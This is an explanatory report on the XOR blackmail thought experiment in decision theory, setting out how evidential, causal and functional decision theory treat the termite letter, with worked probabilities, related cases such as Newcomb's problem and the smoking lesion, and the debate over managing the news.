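# XOR extortion (XOR blackmail): whether an agent should pay, and how choosing by policy justifies refusing

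## The letter and the ideas needed to analyse it

XOR extortion, usually called XOR blackmail in the literature, is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose when she is unsure of the facts. A homeowner receives a letter from a stranger who predicts people's behaviour very accurately and does not lie. The stranger asks her for $1,000 and writes that either she will pay or her house already has a termite infestation that will cost her far more, but not both. The stranger did not cause any infestation and will not remove it. Yet if she pays, she can infer that her house has no termites, and if she refuses, she can infer that it does. The two leading theories of rational choice differ on whether that is a reason to pay.

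"XOR" is short for "exclusive or", an operator from logic and computing. "A XOR B" is true when exactly one of A and B is true, and false when both are true or neither is.

### The scenario

The usual wording is the one that Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, gave to the problem. A woman has heard a rumour that termites have overrun her house. If it is true, the damage will come to $1,000,000. She does not know whether the rumour is true. A greedy and accurate predictor with a strong reputation for honesty has found out, and drafts a letter. In it the predictor tells her that it knows whether she has termites, and that it has sent the letter if and only if exactly one of these conditions holds:

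- the rumour is false, and she is going to pay $1,000 on receiving the letter;
- the rumour is true, and she will not pay on receiving the letter.

The predictor then forecasts what she would do if she received the letter. It sends the letter only if this forecast and what it knows about the house satisfy one of the two conditions. Both can't hold at once, because one requires the rumour to be true and the other requires it to be false. The letter's claim is therefore true whenever the letter is sent.

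An entry on the online forum LessWrong gives a shorter version called the "termite dilemma". In it, the predictor writes that the reader will pay $1,000 XOR her building already has a terrible infestation, and adds that it did not put the termites there. The two wordings are true in the same cases.

In the running example, the damage, L, is $1,000,000 and the demand, c, is $1,000. Soares and Levinstein do not specify how likely the termites are, so the example sets p, the chance of termites before any letter arrives, at 10%. This figure comes from *XOR Blackmail* (Melas Kyriazi, 2023), a set of lecture notes that works through the case with smaller sums. The predictor is perfect unless stated otherwise.

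The outcome depends only on whether the house has termites and whether the owner would pay if she got the letter, which gives four cases.

| The house | If the letter came, the owner | Does the letter come? | What she loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| has termites | would pay | no | $1,000,000 |
| has termites | would refuse | yes | $1,000,000 |
| has no termites | would pay | yes | $1,000 |
| has no termites | would refuse | no | nothing |

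The second column describes a disposition, which is what the owner would do if she received the letter, even if she never does. An owner with termites who would pay receives no letter, so she keeps her $1,000 and loses only the million. An owner without termites who would refuse also receives no letter, and may never learn that a predictor considered sending her one.

*Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is an exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI. In it, Soares sorts the same four possibilities by whether the letter arrives. If the owner would pay, the only consistent possibilities are either a letter without termites or termites without a letter. If she would refuse, they are either a letter with termites or neither.

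Suppose that 1,000 owners would all pay if they got the letter. At p = 10%, 100 of them have termites and get no letter, while the other 900 have no termites and get the letter. Among 1,000 owners who would all refuse, the 100 with termites get the letter and the other 900 do not. The letter is therefore good news for any payer who gets it and bad news for any refuser. Nine times as many payers as refusers get the letter, but both groups have the same number of infested houses.

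The predictor need not be perfect. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) assume an infallible predictor to simplify the exposition, and say that substituting a fallible one is a trivial exercise. Soares told his correspondent that the problem still works if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even 51%, provided that the termites cost enough more than the demand.

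### What the reader of the letter knows

The owner knows the rule by which the predictor sends letters, and she trusts the predictor's honesty and skill. Once she has the letter, she can therefore rule out two rows of the table. Either her house has termites and she will refuse to pay, or it has none and she will pay. She also knows how much the termites would cost her and how much she would have to pay the predictor.

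She does not know which of the two it is. Each possibility links the condition of her house to a choice she has not yet made, so once she decides whether to pay, she can infer the condition of the house without inspecting it.

The house first either gets termites or doesn't. The predictor then finds out which, predicts whether the owner would pay, and either sends the letter or withholds it. The owner decides last, so her decision can't affect whether she has termites, and her $1,000 doesn't pay for a pest controller. The payment doesn't prevent the predictor from doing anything either, because the predictor has no further action to take. It didn't cause the infestation and can't make it better or worse. Yudkowsky, in the LessWrong entry, objects to the word "blackmail" for this reason. If an owner with termites did pay, she would lose $1,001,000. With a perfect predictor no such owner exists,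 but people who ask what would happen if they paid still use that figure in their reasoning.

### Where the case comes from

The problem first appeared as "Evidential Blackmail" in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), a MIRI technical report posted to the preprint server arXiv in July 2015. In that version, the recipient is an AI system that trades on the stock market, the sender is a researcher who has read its source code, and a company scandal involving far larger sums replaces the termites. The sending rule is the same. The report was about how to specify good decision-making for highly capable AI systems, and Soares and Fallenstein used the problem to argue that evidential reasoning was inadequate for this.

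The termites and the name "XOR Blackmail" came in two papers from 2017, one by Yudkowsky and Soares and the other by Soares and Levinstein, who presented theirs at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle that May. Soares and Levinstein explained in a note that they preferred the case to an older one, the smoking lesion, in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, because only the older case needs an agent who is uncertain about her own desires. Both papers use the same letter, credit the problem to Soares and Fallenstein, and argue for functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of March 2017, calls XOR blackmail "a new decision problem", but although the name and the termites were new, the structure was not entirely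 new.

A revised version, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), appeared three years later in *The Journal of Philosophy*. In the workshop paper's diagram of the problem, the predictor's decision to send the letter depends only on the infestation. The journal manuscript adds a node for the agent's predisposition, and both the letter and her act depend on it. This fits the story better, because the predictor needs some information about the agent to forecast what she would do.

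The case is still in use. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) lists it with Newcomb's problem among the "exotic" problems on which the two main theories tend to prescribe different acts.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Both theories start from expected value. The expected value of an uncertain prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. In the running example, a homeowner who has received no letter and knows of no predictor faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000,000, so her expected loss is $100,000. The dollar amounts represent how much she cares about each outcome, which decision theorists call utility.

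They also need conditional probability, the probability of one thing supposing that another is true. It is written P(A | B) and equals the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability of B. Melas Kyriazi begins with an owner who is equally likely to be a payer or a refuser. The chance that she has termites and gets the letter is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, and the chance that she has no termites and gets it is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. So the letter arrives half the time, and the probability of termites given the letter is 5% divided by 50%, or 10%, the same as before it arrived. But the probability is zero given the letter and payment, and 100% given the letter and refusal.

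Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news. It values each act by supposing that the agent performs it and asking how things would then probably stand:

value of act *a* under EDT = the sum, over all states *s* of the world, of P(*s* | *a*) × the value of doing *a* in *s*

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose effects are best. It keeps everything in the formula except the probability:

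value of act *a* under CDT = the sum, over all states *s*, of P(*s* | do(*a*)) × the value of doing *a* in *s*

The notation "do(*a*)", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes an intervention that sets the act to *a*, lets everything the act influences change accordingly, and leaves the rest as it was. For example, rain makes people carry umbrellas, so seeing someone with an umbrella raises the probability of rain, but handing someone an umbrella does not. For most everyday choices the two formulas agree, because an act is usually evidence of its effects and little else.

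Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which evidential and causal decision theory recommend different choices. The physicist William Newcomb invented it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to the literature in 1969. In the version in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a transparent box holds £1,000 and a blue box hides its contents. The chooser may take the blue box alone or take both. The night before, a demon scanned her brain to predict her choice. It put £1,000,000 in the blue box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

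Suppose she is 95% confident in the prediction. Under EDT, she evaluates each choice by what it would indicate about the blue box. Taking only the blue box indicates a 95% chance that it holds the million, for an expected £950,000. Taking both indicates a 5% chance of £1,001,000 and a 95% chance of £1,000, for an expected £51,000, so she takes only the blue box. Under CDT, she treats the contents as fixed, since the demon filled the box or left it empty last night and nothing she does now can change that. Taking both boxes yields £1,000 more whatever the chance that the million is there, so she takes both. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without reaching a consensus.

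The letter resembles Newcomb's problem in that a forecast matches the agent's choice although the choice does not cause the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the demon's forecast determines whether there is a million dollars in the box. Here the predictor's forecast affects only whether the letter arrives, since any million-dollar damage to the house was settled before the forecast was made. The owner also sees a result of the forecast before she chooses, whereas the Newcomb chooser cannot see inside the closed box.

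### Policies and logical correlation

The letter is a clue about what the predictor foresaw, so it helps to separate the owner's act from her policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. The owner has a demand to answer only if the letter comes. If we ignore policies that choose at random, she can therefore have a policy of paying if the letter comes or a policy of refusing if it comes.

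Someone who evaluates an act after receiving the letter considers only the two rows of the truth table in which it arrives, but someone who evaluates a policy has to consider all four. Melas Kyriazi treats the policy as a separate variable and draws arrows to show what affects what. The termites and the policy determine whether the letter comes, the letter and the policy determine whether the owner pays, and the termites and the payment determine how much the owner loses. In her model, the policy does not affect the termites.

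A forecast made on Monday can match a decision made on Friday even if neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If someone types 6288 + 1048 into each, anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, because both displays depend on the same sum. No signal passes between the calculators, and they may differ in design.

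Two facts are logically correlated when they go together because both follow from the same computation, although neither causes the other. Soares and Fallenstein had already described parts of the world as "logically correlated with (but not causally connected to)" an agent's action. They expected such links wherever other parties know how an agent makes decisions and act on what they expect her to do, even if that knowledge is imperfect. A predictor that can work through the owner's reasoning in advance is like the second calculator, and its forecast of her answer is logically correlated with the answer she gives.

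The termites are not part of that computation. Among all owners in the running example, 10% of those who would pay have termites, and so do 10% of those who would refuse. Payment and infestation are correlated only among the owners who received the letter, because the predictor chose whom to write to by comparing the two.

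## Why evidential reasoning pays

An owner who follows EDT pays the $1,000. Her argument is short:

1. The letter is true, so exactly one of these holds: she will pay, or her house has termites.
2. Given the letter, then, she pays exactly if there are no termites.
3. The right act is the one with the highest expected value, conditional on her performing it and on everything else she knows.
4. Conditional on paying, she loses $1,000. Conditional on refusing, she loses $1,000,000.
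5. So she should pay.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the name Eve to an imaginary agent who reasons in this way.

This reasoning doesn't depend on how likely termites were before the letter came. With a perfect predictor, Eve would pay whether that chance was 10%, as in the running example, or one in a million. She would also pay any amount up to $999,999, because she expects to lose $1,000,000 if she refuses.

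Most critics accept the factual premises. The predictor is, by stipulation, honest and never wrong, so the link between payment and termites follows logically. A follower of CDT who holds the letter and means to refuse is as sure as Eve that her house has termites, but she rejects the rule that ranks acts by their conditional expectation. Soares and Levinstein also reject it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, because it makes an agent weigh every correlation between her act and the world, including ones they consider spurious. They point out that people's willingness to pay such letters does not change how often they get termites. Soares and Fallenstein object to the rule for the same reason.

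Supporters of FDT also object to the words "given the letter". Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking an FDT agent who has termites, and who has refused to pay, what would have happened if she had paid. She answers that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. Eve treats the letter as fixed when she compares paying with refusing, but the FDT agent does not. Anyone who chooses by policy makes a similar objection, because a policy also covers the cases in which no letter comes.

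In the LessWrong entry *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky notes that when the evidential reasoner pays, her payment makes the predictor's statement true. If the owner of a termite-free house were someone who would refuse to pay, the predictor could not send her the letter without lying.

### When the predictor makes mistakes

The letter is certain to be true only if the predictor is perfect. Suppose instead that it forecasts correctly with probability *a*, whether or not the house has termites, and that it still follows its rule for sending letters. An owner who will refuse can then get the letter in two ways. She may have termites and the predictor may correctly foresee her refusal, which has probability *pa*. Or she may have no termites and the predictor may wrongly expect her to pay, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). So:

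P(termites | letter, refuse) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

For an owner who will pay, the correct and mistaken forecasts swap places:

P(termites | letter, pay) = *p*(1 − *a*) / (*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

The table applies these formulas to the running example, with *p* at 10%. Its figures and the thresholds below were calculated for this report, not taken from the literature.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Chance of termites if she refuses | Chance of termites if she pays | Expected loss if she refuses | Expected loss if she pays |
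|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 99% | 91.7% | 0.1% | $916,667 | $2,121 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.2% | $500,000 | $13,195 |
| 51% | 10.4% | 9.6% | $103,659 | $97,457 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | $100,000 | $101,000 |

At 90% accuracy, a refuser who gets the letter is as likely to have a sound house as an infested one, so the letter is as likely to be false as true, even though the predictor sent it in good faith. EDT still recommends paying, because a 50% chance of losing a million dollars is far worse than paying $1,000 and having a 1.2% chance of that loss.

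EDT recommends paying unless the predictor does little better than a coin toss. It compares the probability of termites given refusal with the probability given payment, and recommends paying if the gap between them, multiplied by the damage L, exceeds the demand c. In the running example, the gap has to exceed 0.1 percentage points. Near 50% accuracy, each extra point of accuracy widens the gap by about 8*p*(1 − *p*) points, which is 0.72 points when *p* is 10%. EDT therefore recommends paying as long as accuracy is above about 50.14%. Soares's guess that 51% would be enough is correct for these numbers.

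### The stock trader in the original version

The numbers in the 2015 problem, Evidential Blackmail, leave much less margin for error. Soares and Fallenstein describe a stock-trading AI system that assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would force one company's chief executive to resign. If that happened, the system would expect to lose $150 million. A researcher has found out whether there is going to be a scandal, and he can perfectly predict how the system will respond to a message.

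His message asks for $100 million, and he sends it by the same rule as the termite letter, with the scandal in place of the termites. An evidential reasoner who gets the message pays, because its loss is $100 million conditional on paying and $150 million conditional on refusing.

Before any message arrives, the expected loss from the scandal is 0.4% of $150 million, or $0.6 million. That is the whole expected loss for a system that would refuse the researcher. A system that would pay also has a 99.6% chance of getting the message and sending $100 million, which raises its expected loss to about $100.2 million. The demand is more than 160 times the expected loss from the scandal, and paying it does nothing to prevent the scandal.

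The researcher can do this because he knows both whether there is a scandal and whether the system would pay. If it would pay, his rule allows him to write only when there is no scandal. Out of 1,000 such systems, he would write, on average, to the 996 without a scandal and collect $100 million from each. The other four would lose $150 million each without hearing from him. If the system would refuse, he writes only when there is a scandal, and he collects nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more generally that a competent predictor who knows Eve can reliably take her money by giving her "cleverly-crafted items of good news".

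Soares and Fallenstein assumed a perfect predictor for simplicity, but the assumption matters a great deal with these numbers. If the researcher were right 99% of the time, a system that refused after getting the message would put the chance of a scandal at only about 28%. Its expected loss would be about $43 million, well below the $100 million demand, so EDT would recommend refusing. EDT recommends paying only if the researcher's accuracy is above about 99.8%. Even rare mistakes remove the reason to pay because the scandal is so unlikely beforehand and the demand is such a large share of the damage. The termite version is a better test of EDT because the fallibility of real predictors doesn't undermine its result.

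### The charge of managing the news

The main complaint about EDT predates both versions of the problem. In *Causal decision theory*, which first appeared in 1981, the philosopher David Lewis (1988) objected that the noncausal theory "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about things that the agent cannot control. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, explains that EDT recommends the act that brings good news, even if another act would have left things better. An owner who pays the letter seems to follow this policy. She gets the good news that her house is sound, but she is $1,000 poorer than if she had refused.

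Lewis also wrote that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", but the comparison can mislead. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, points out that an ostrich in the plain sense would manipulate her own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that made her think everything was wonderful. EDT does not recommend the pill, because taking it is evidence only that she will soon think things are wonderful, not that they are. The objection must instead be that EDT gives weight to real evidence the agent produces by acting, even when her act does not affect what the evidence is about.

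Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis's verdict but think he used the wrong case to support it. They divide the state of the world into upstream factors, which the act cannot influence, and downstream factors, which it can. The formulas for EDT and CDT then differ in a single term. For an act A and upstream factors K, EDT uses P(K | A) where CDT uses P(K). The termites are upstream of the payment, so the theories disagree about the letter only because EDT uses P(termites | pay) and CDT uses P(termites), both taken given the letter.

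Lewis's own example was Newcomb's problem, in which EDT recommends taking only the closed box. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that this does not establish that EDT manages the news, because philosophers still disagree about the right answer and because some theories that do not manage the news also recommend taking one box. FDT uses an equation of the same form as CDT's, but treats everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure, including the prediction, as downstream. Under cohesive decision theory, which Christopher Meacham proposed in 2010, an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life. Both theories recommend taking only the closed box, but not because the act is good news. Recommending one box therefore cannot by itself show that a theory manages the news.

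Their replacement is a case they call Torture. John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First they put him in a cell for two rounds, and a light flashes in each. After heads, the light is green with 90% probability and red with 10%. After tails, those chances are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that it shows red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory. John is certain that he always makes the same choice on seeing red. He now sees a red light and does not know which round it is.

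Paying cannot affect the coin, but it does affect what John can infer from a red light. If he is someone who pays, some of the red lights he sees are red only because he rigged the device in the round before. To simplify the calculation, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one flash bright and the other dim. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If he does not pay on red, he would see a dim red light at some point in 90% of cases where the first coin landed tails and 10% of cases where it landed heads. If he does pay, the figures rise to 94.5% and 14.5%. His probability of torture is therefore 90% if he refuses and 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145), or about 86.7%, if he pays. Reducing the chance of torture by about three percentage points is worth far more than a dollar, so under EDT he should pay. Under both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar.

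The second coin avoids an objection about how people should reason when they do not know what time it is. According to the Relevance Limiting Thesis, John learns no more about the first coin from "I see red now" than from "I see red at least once". If the red flashes are identical, his chance of torture on this view is about 84% whether he pays or not, so even EDT gives him no reason to pay. If one flash is bright and the other dim, John never has the same experience twice, and the objection no longer applies. For readers who think a rational agent would not lose his memory, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing John's other round with a twin who is sure to make the same choices.

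EDT also recommends paying to avoid information in some other cases that Isaacs and Levinstein consider less damaging. In their Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the closed box unless the chooser pays them $1. If she knows the contents, she will take both boxes whatever she has seen, and the predictor, who foresaw this, will probably have left the closed box empty. An evidential chooser therefore pays to stay ignorant. Her dollar prevents a later choice that she already regards as a mistake, whereas no later choice depends on whether John rigs the light. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a biotech company the day before each attack and could pay extra for random false alarms. The false alarms would make each warning less worrying, but she would have just as many migraines. EDT would not advise her to buy them, since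 the purchase is no evidence that she will have fewer migraines. But if she got a warning, it would be good news to learn that she had bought false alarms in the past. John's payment gives him this kind of news, because it is evidence that he also paid in the other round.

Isaacs and Levinstein think that the XOR letter also supports Lewis's charge, though less strongly than Torture does. Torture needs no exotic predictor, since John only has to predict himself, and it shows an evidential agent tampering with a signal to make it more reassuring. The homeowner's letter has already come, so she isn't tampering with it, and she pays because of what her payment reveals about it. But the letter needs no memory loss and no theory of how to reason about one's place in time. It also involves more decisive news, since she can be certain she has no termites if she pays and certain she has them if she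 refuses. Finally, a reader could reject Torture by doubting Isaacs and Levinstein's probabilities, whereas the letter's probabilities follow from the rule for sending it.

### Which owners to compare

Evidentialists have a good reply based on how much money owners lose. Among owners who receive the letter, every payer loses $1,000 and every refuser loses $1,000,000. If refusing were rational, evidentialists argue, refusers should not end up so much worse off.

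Philosophers call this style of argument "Why ain'cha rich?", and evidentialists have long used it against CDT. *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) sets out Ahmed and Huw Price's 2012 version. In Newcomb problems, taking one box brings a higher average return than taking both. Everyone can see this, so taking one box foreseeably does better, and CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. The same argument seems to apply to the letter if "paying" replaces "taking one box" and the average covers only people who have received the letter.

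Across all owners, however, refusers do better on average. Payers have termites exactly as often as refusers do, and payers with sound houses also give the predictor $1,000 each. Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, so the dispute is over which one should guide an owner's decision.

The source of the difference is easier to see with a fallible predictor. If the predictor is perfect, all the letter's recipients with termites are refusers and all those without are payers, so we can't compare a payer and a refuser whose houses are in the same condition. If it is 90% accurate, the recipients include payers and refusers both with and without termites. The next table starts with 1,000 owners who would pay and 1,000 who would refuse, and counts those who get the letter.

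| Condition of the house | Payers who get the letter | What each payer loses | Refusers who get the letter | What each refuser loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| termites | 10 | $1,001,000 | 90 | $1,000,000 |
| no termites | 810 | $1,000 | 90 | nothing |
| either | 820 | $13,195 on average | 180 | $500,000 on average |

Refusers do better by $1,000 both among owners with termites and among owners without them. But when the two groups are combined, payers do better by almost $487,000. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, arises because most of the payers the predictor wrote to had sound houses, while half of the refusers it wrote to had termites. Causal decision theorists answer the Newcomb argument in the same way. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, they say that the evidentialist has compared the wrong groups, because people who take both boxes do better among those who face a full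 box and among those who face an empty one.

Suppose the predictor sent its demand to every owner in town instead of choosing recipients. Payers and refusers would then have termites equally often, and payers would be $1,000 poorer. Paying does nothing for the house in either case. In the original case, payers who receive letters have termites less often than refusers who receive them because of how the predictor chooses recipients.

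An evidentialist can answer that this owner should use all her evidence. She knows that her letter came from the predictor, not from an indiscriminate sender, and she knows how the predictor chooses. Since she did get a letter, she has no obvious reason to care about an average that includes owners who never got one. This is a fair point, but it does not yet support paying. A follower of CDT also takes the letter into account when she estimates the chance of termites. She differs only in not counting her own act as further evidence while she is still deciding whether to perform it. Followers of EDT and CDT disagree about whether an act under consideration counts as evidence the agent already has, and the principle that one should use all one's evidence does not settle that question.

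The letter, however, weakens the evidentialist's appeal to results. In Newcomb's problem, she can point to the whole population of choosers, where one-boxers are richer. In Torture, Isaacs and Levinstein observe, people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't. Evidential agents have fewer cases of torture per red light only because they produce extra red lights. The homeowners are in much the same position. Payers suffer fewer infestations per letter only because many more letters go to payers with sound houses. To claim that payers do better, the evidentialist has to leave out the owners who got no letter, and the predictor decided who those owners were.

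Weatherson doubts that EDT can use such arguments. In his example, a chooser sees the result of a fair coin toss and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed, and her payoff depends on the coin, her announcement and the guess. EDT and the causal theory that Gallow defends both recommend "Up" after heads and differ only after tails. Agents who follow EDT average 42 units, and those who follow Gallow's theory average 127. But most of that advantage comes from a single payoff of 400, which is available only after heads. If that payoff were below 60, EDT would have the higher average, although neither theory makes it relevant to the choice after tails. Average returns therefore indicate which theory an agent would have done best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT, like Gallow's theory, evaluates a choice by the outcomes still possible when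 it is made.

If an evidentialist defends her theory by its track record in Newcomb's problem, she can't consistently dismiss its record among homeowners. But critics can't refute her simply by adding up all the owners' losses, because she never claimed that paying was the best disposition to have before the letter came.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a comparison of returns fair. In 2019 Ian Wells described a case in which followers of EDT predictably end up poorer than followers of CDT. Ahmed replied that the two groups were not in equivalent situations, because they had different evidence about their own later choices. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this criticism. Weatherson rejects it, arguing that the same standard would rule out the comparison in Newcomb's problem, where someone who expects to take one box also expects to find it full. If Ahmed's standard is right, it also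 counts against comparing owners who have received the letter, because an owner who knows she will pay is already confident that her house is sound, while one who knows she will refuse expects termites.

To show what paying achieves, a comparison should match owners in everything that paying cannot change. Comparing all owners does this, because payers and refusers have the same rate of infestation. So does comparing letter-holders whose houses are in the same condition. Payers end up worse off in both comparisons. Comparing all letter-holders does not match owners in this way, though it does correctly forecast what an owner will find once she has chosen. That forecast supports paying only if it is itself a reason to act, and the critics reject this rule for ranking acts. The case cannot prove them right to someone who accepts the rule, but it does show that owners who follow it end up worse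 off on average than owners who refuse to pay.

A critic may instead judge the payment from before the letter arrived. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes this as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, perhaps hypothetical, time. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem, and EDT fails it here, since no owner would commit in advance to paying. The paper adds that, for CDT, the best commitment can depend on which earlier standpoint one takes. The standpoint also matters for an evidential homeowner, since she would commit to paying if she began planning only after opening the envelope. Even then, as Treutlein (2017) points out in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, if the predictor works by simulating her, she cannot be sure that she is not the simulation.

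## Whether an evidential reasoner can find grounds to refuse

An owner could accept EDT's rule for ranking acts and still refuse, if paying stopped being good news once she counted all her evidence. There are two arguments that this happens. The first is that an owner who knows her own inclinations learns nothing more from her act. The second is that a predictor that forecasts by simulation leaves her unsure whether she is the real owner or a copy. In both cases she still chooses a single act after reading the letter, whereas an owner who committed herself before it arrived would be choosing a policy.

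### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

Defenders of EDT first appealed to self-knowledge to deal with the smoking lesion, a case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms (1980). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. Smoking is harmless and worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She can't observe whether she has the lesion. CDT tells her to smoke. EDT seems to tell her to abstain, because smokers have the lesion more often than non-smokers.

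The philosopher Ellery Eells replied that this leaves out what the agent knows about herself. The lesion influences her choice only by making her want to smoke, and she can feel that want (the "tickle" of the tickle defence) before she decides. Once she has counted the want as evidence, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion.

Suppose, for example, that 500 people in 1,000 have the lesion, and that 450 of them feel the urge to smoke, as do 50 of the 500 people without it. Of the people who feel the urge, 80% smoke, and of the people who don't, 10% smoke. Then 81% of smokers have the lesion but only 25% of non-smokers do. Among the people who feel the urge, however, 90% of the 400 who smoke have the lesion, and so do 90% of the 100 who abstain. A woman who feels the urge already has a 90% chance of having the lesion, and abstaining is no evidence of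 a lower chance. Under EDT, she should therefore smoke.

Casper (2020) notes that even here the defence can fail if the agent has no good model of her own mind, or if she regards herself as one of a group who all decide in much the same way. Casper makes this point in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, a survey of reasoning mistakes that advanced AI systems might make.

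Richard Jeffrey, who gave evidential theory its standard form, proposed a related test called ratification. An agent should choose only an act that still looks best when she supposes she has decided on it. If she has decided to abstain, she is fairly confident that she has no lesion. Given that confidence, a cigarette would bring her $1,000 and lose her nothing, so abstaining fails the test. If she has decided to smoke, she thinks the lesion likely, but abstaining wouldn't remove it, so smoking passes.

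Yudkowsky and Soares accept that EDT can escape the smoking lesion in this way. They agree with Eells that the case is contrived because it needs an agent who is unsure of her own desires. They also argue, in EDT's defense, that if everyone in the population followed EDT and abstained, smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. The statistics can therefore be true only if the agent lives among people who decide differently from her, and she must be unaware of this to be worried by them. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers drop the case.

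An owner who pays after receiving the letter has accurate beliefs, since every recipient who pays does have a sound house, and she can be sure of what she wants. This is why Soares and Fallenstein offered their original version as a case that Eells's defence does not cover.

### A predictor that never errs

With a perfect predictor, the letter links termites directly to whether the recipient pays, whatever her inclinations. Suppose that Eve, the imaginary follower of EDT, notices a strong urge to pay. The urge is good evidence that her house is sound, but paying would be better evidence. If she refused despite the urge, the predictor would have foreseen that too, and the letter would mean that she has termites. The same is true of any other fact about herself that leaves both acts possible. This differs from the smoking lesion, where the urge makes the act uninformative.

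Casper shows that the difference comes from the perfect correlation, not from the change from lungs to houses. In his variant of the smoking case, an honest, all-knowing predictor tells the agent that she either has the lesion and will smoke or has no lesion and will not. EDT now tells her to abstain, even if she knows her own urges.

Ratification doesn't give Eve grounds to refuse either. Paying passes Jeffrey's test and refusing fails it, because paying looks best whichever act she expects to choose. If she is nearly sure that she will pay, she is nearly sure that her house is sound, but refusing would still indicate termites. If she is nearly sure that she will refuse, she expects termites, but paying would still indicate a sound house.

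EDT evaluates an act by conditioning on it, and conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. As the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn observed in 1977, an evidential agent who is certain of her choice therefore has nothing to compare it with. If Eve is certain whether she will pay or refuse, she does what she is certain she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the only way to keep her from paying is to reduce her probability of paying to zero.

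They then use an objection that James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, raised in 2007. A theory of rational choice is supposed to tell an agent what to do, but EDT leads Eve to refuse only after somebody has worked out that refusing is better and persuaded her that she will refuse. The objection is fair if Eve's certainty comes from outside her own deliberation. It would not apply to an agent whose own deliberation led her to expect refusal, but with a perfect predictor, Eve's deliberation leads her toward paying as long as she gives paying any chance at all.

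An evidentialist might say that no sane agent is completely certain of what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with the Cosmic Ray Problem. An agent may take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain, making her do the opposite of what she otherwise would and leaving her in need of a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose Eve believes that she almost always takes the $1. She would then see taking $100 as a sign that a ray had hit her and that she would end up $900 down, so she takes the $1, and her belief stays true. A small doubt lets her consider the other option, but it also makes choosing that option evidence of a bad outcome.

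In the letter case, the same doubt pushes her towards paying. Suppose Eve expects to refuse unless a cosmic ray makes her pay, and the predictor foresees cosmic rays. Paying would cost her $1,000 for the demand and $1,000 for the hospital, but it would mean she had no termites. She pays because she would rather lose $2,000 than $1,000,000.

### A predictor that reads her inclinations

An Eve who knows little about herself still pays when the predictor occasionally makes mistakes. Whether an Eve who knows herself well pays depends on how the mistakes happen.

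Suppose the predictor always correctly detects the inclination an owner has after deliberating, but can't foresee the one owner in a hundred who slips and does the opposite. It is then 99% accurate about acts. An owner who finds she is inclined to pay can infer from the letter that her house is sound. It would still be sound if she slipped and refused, so under EDT she should keep her $1,000. An owner who finds she is inclined to refuse can infer that she has termites. Paying would not be evidence against them, so she should refuse too.

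So a self-aware evidential owner refuses to pay this predictor, and refusing is stable. Noticing an inclination to pay undermines it, but noticing an inclination to refuse does not. Refusing also passes Jeffrey's test, while paying fails it. If she has decided to pay, the house is sound and refusing would save $1,000. If she has decided to refuse, the house has termites and paying would only add to the loss. Isaacs and Levinstein distrust ratification because it forbids every option in some problems, but in this one it always permits one. Joyce's objection also fails, because the owner works out what she will do from her own inclination, without being told.

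The revised diagram in the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which adds a node for the agent's predisposition, has this shape. In the diagram, once she knows her predisposition and has the letter, her act is no further evidence about termites. But if her predisposition always determines her act, knowing it makes her certain what she will do, and Spohn's difficulty arises again.

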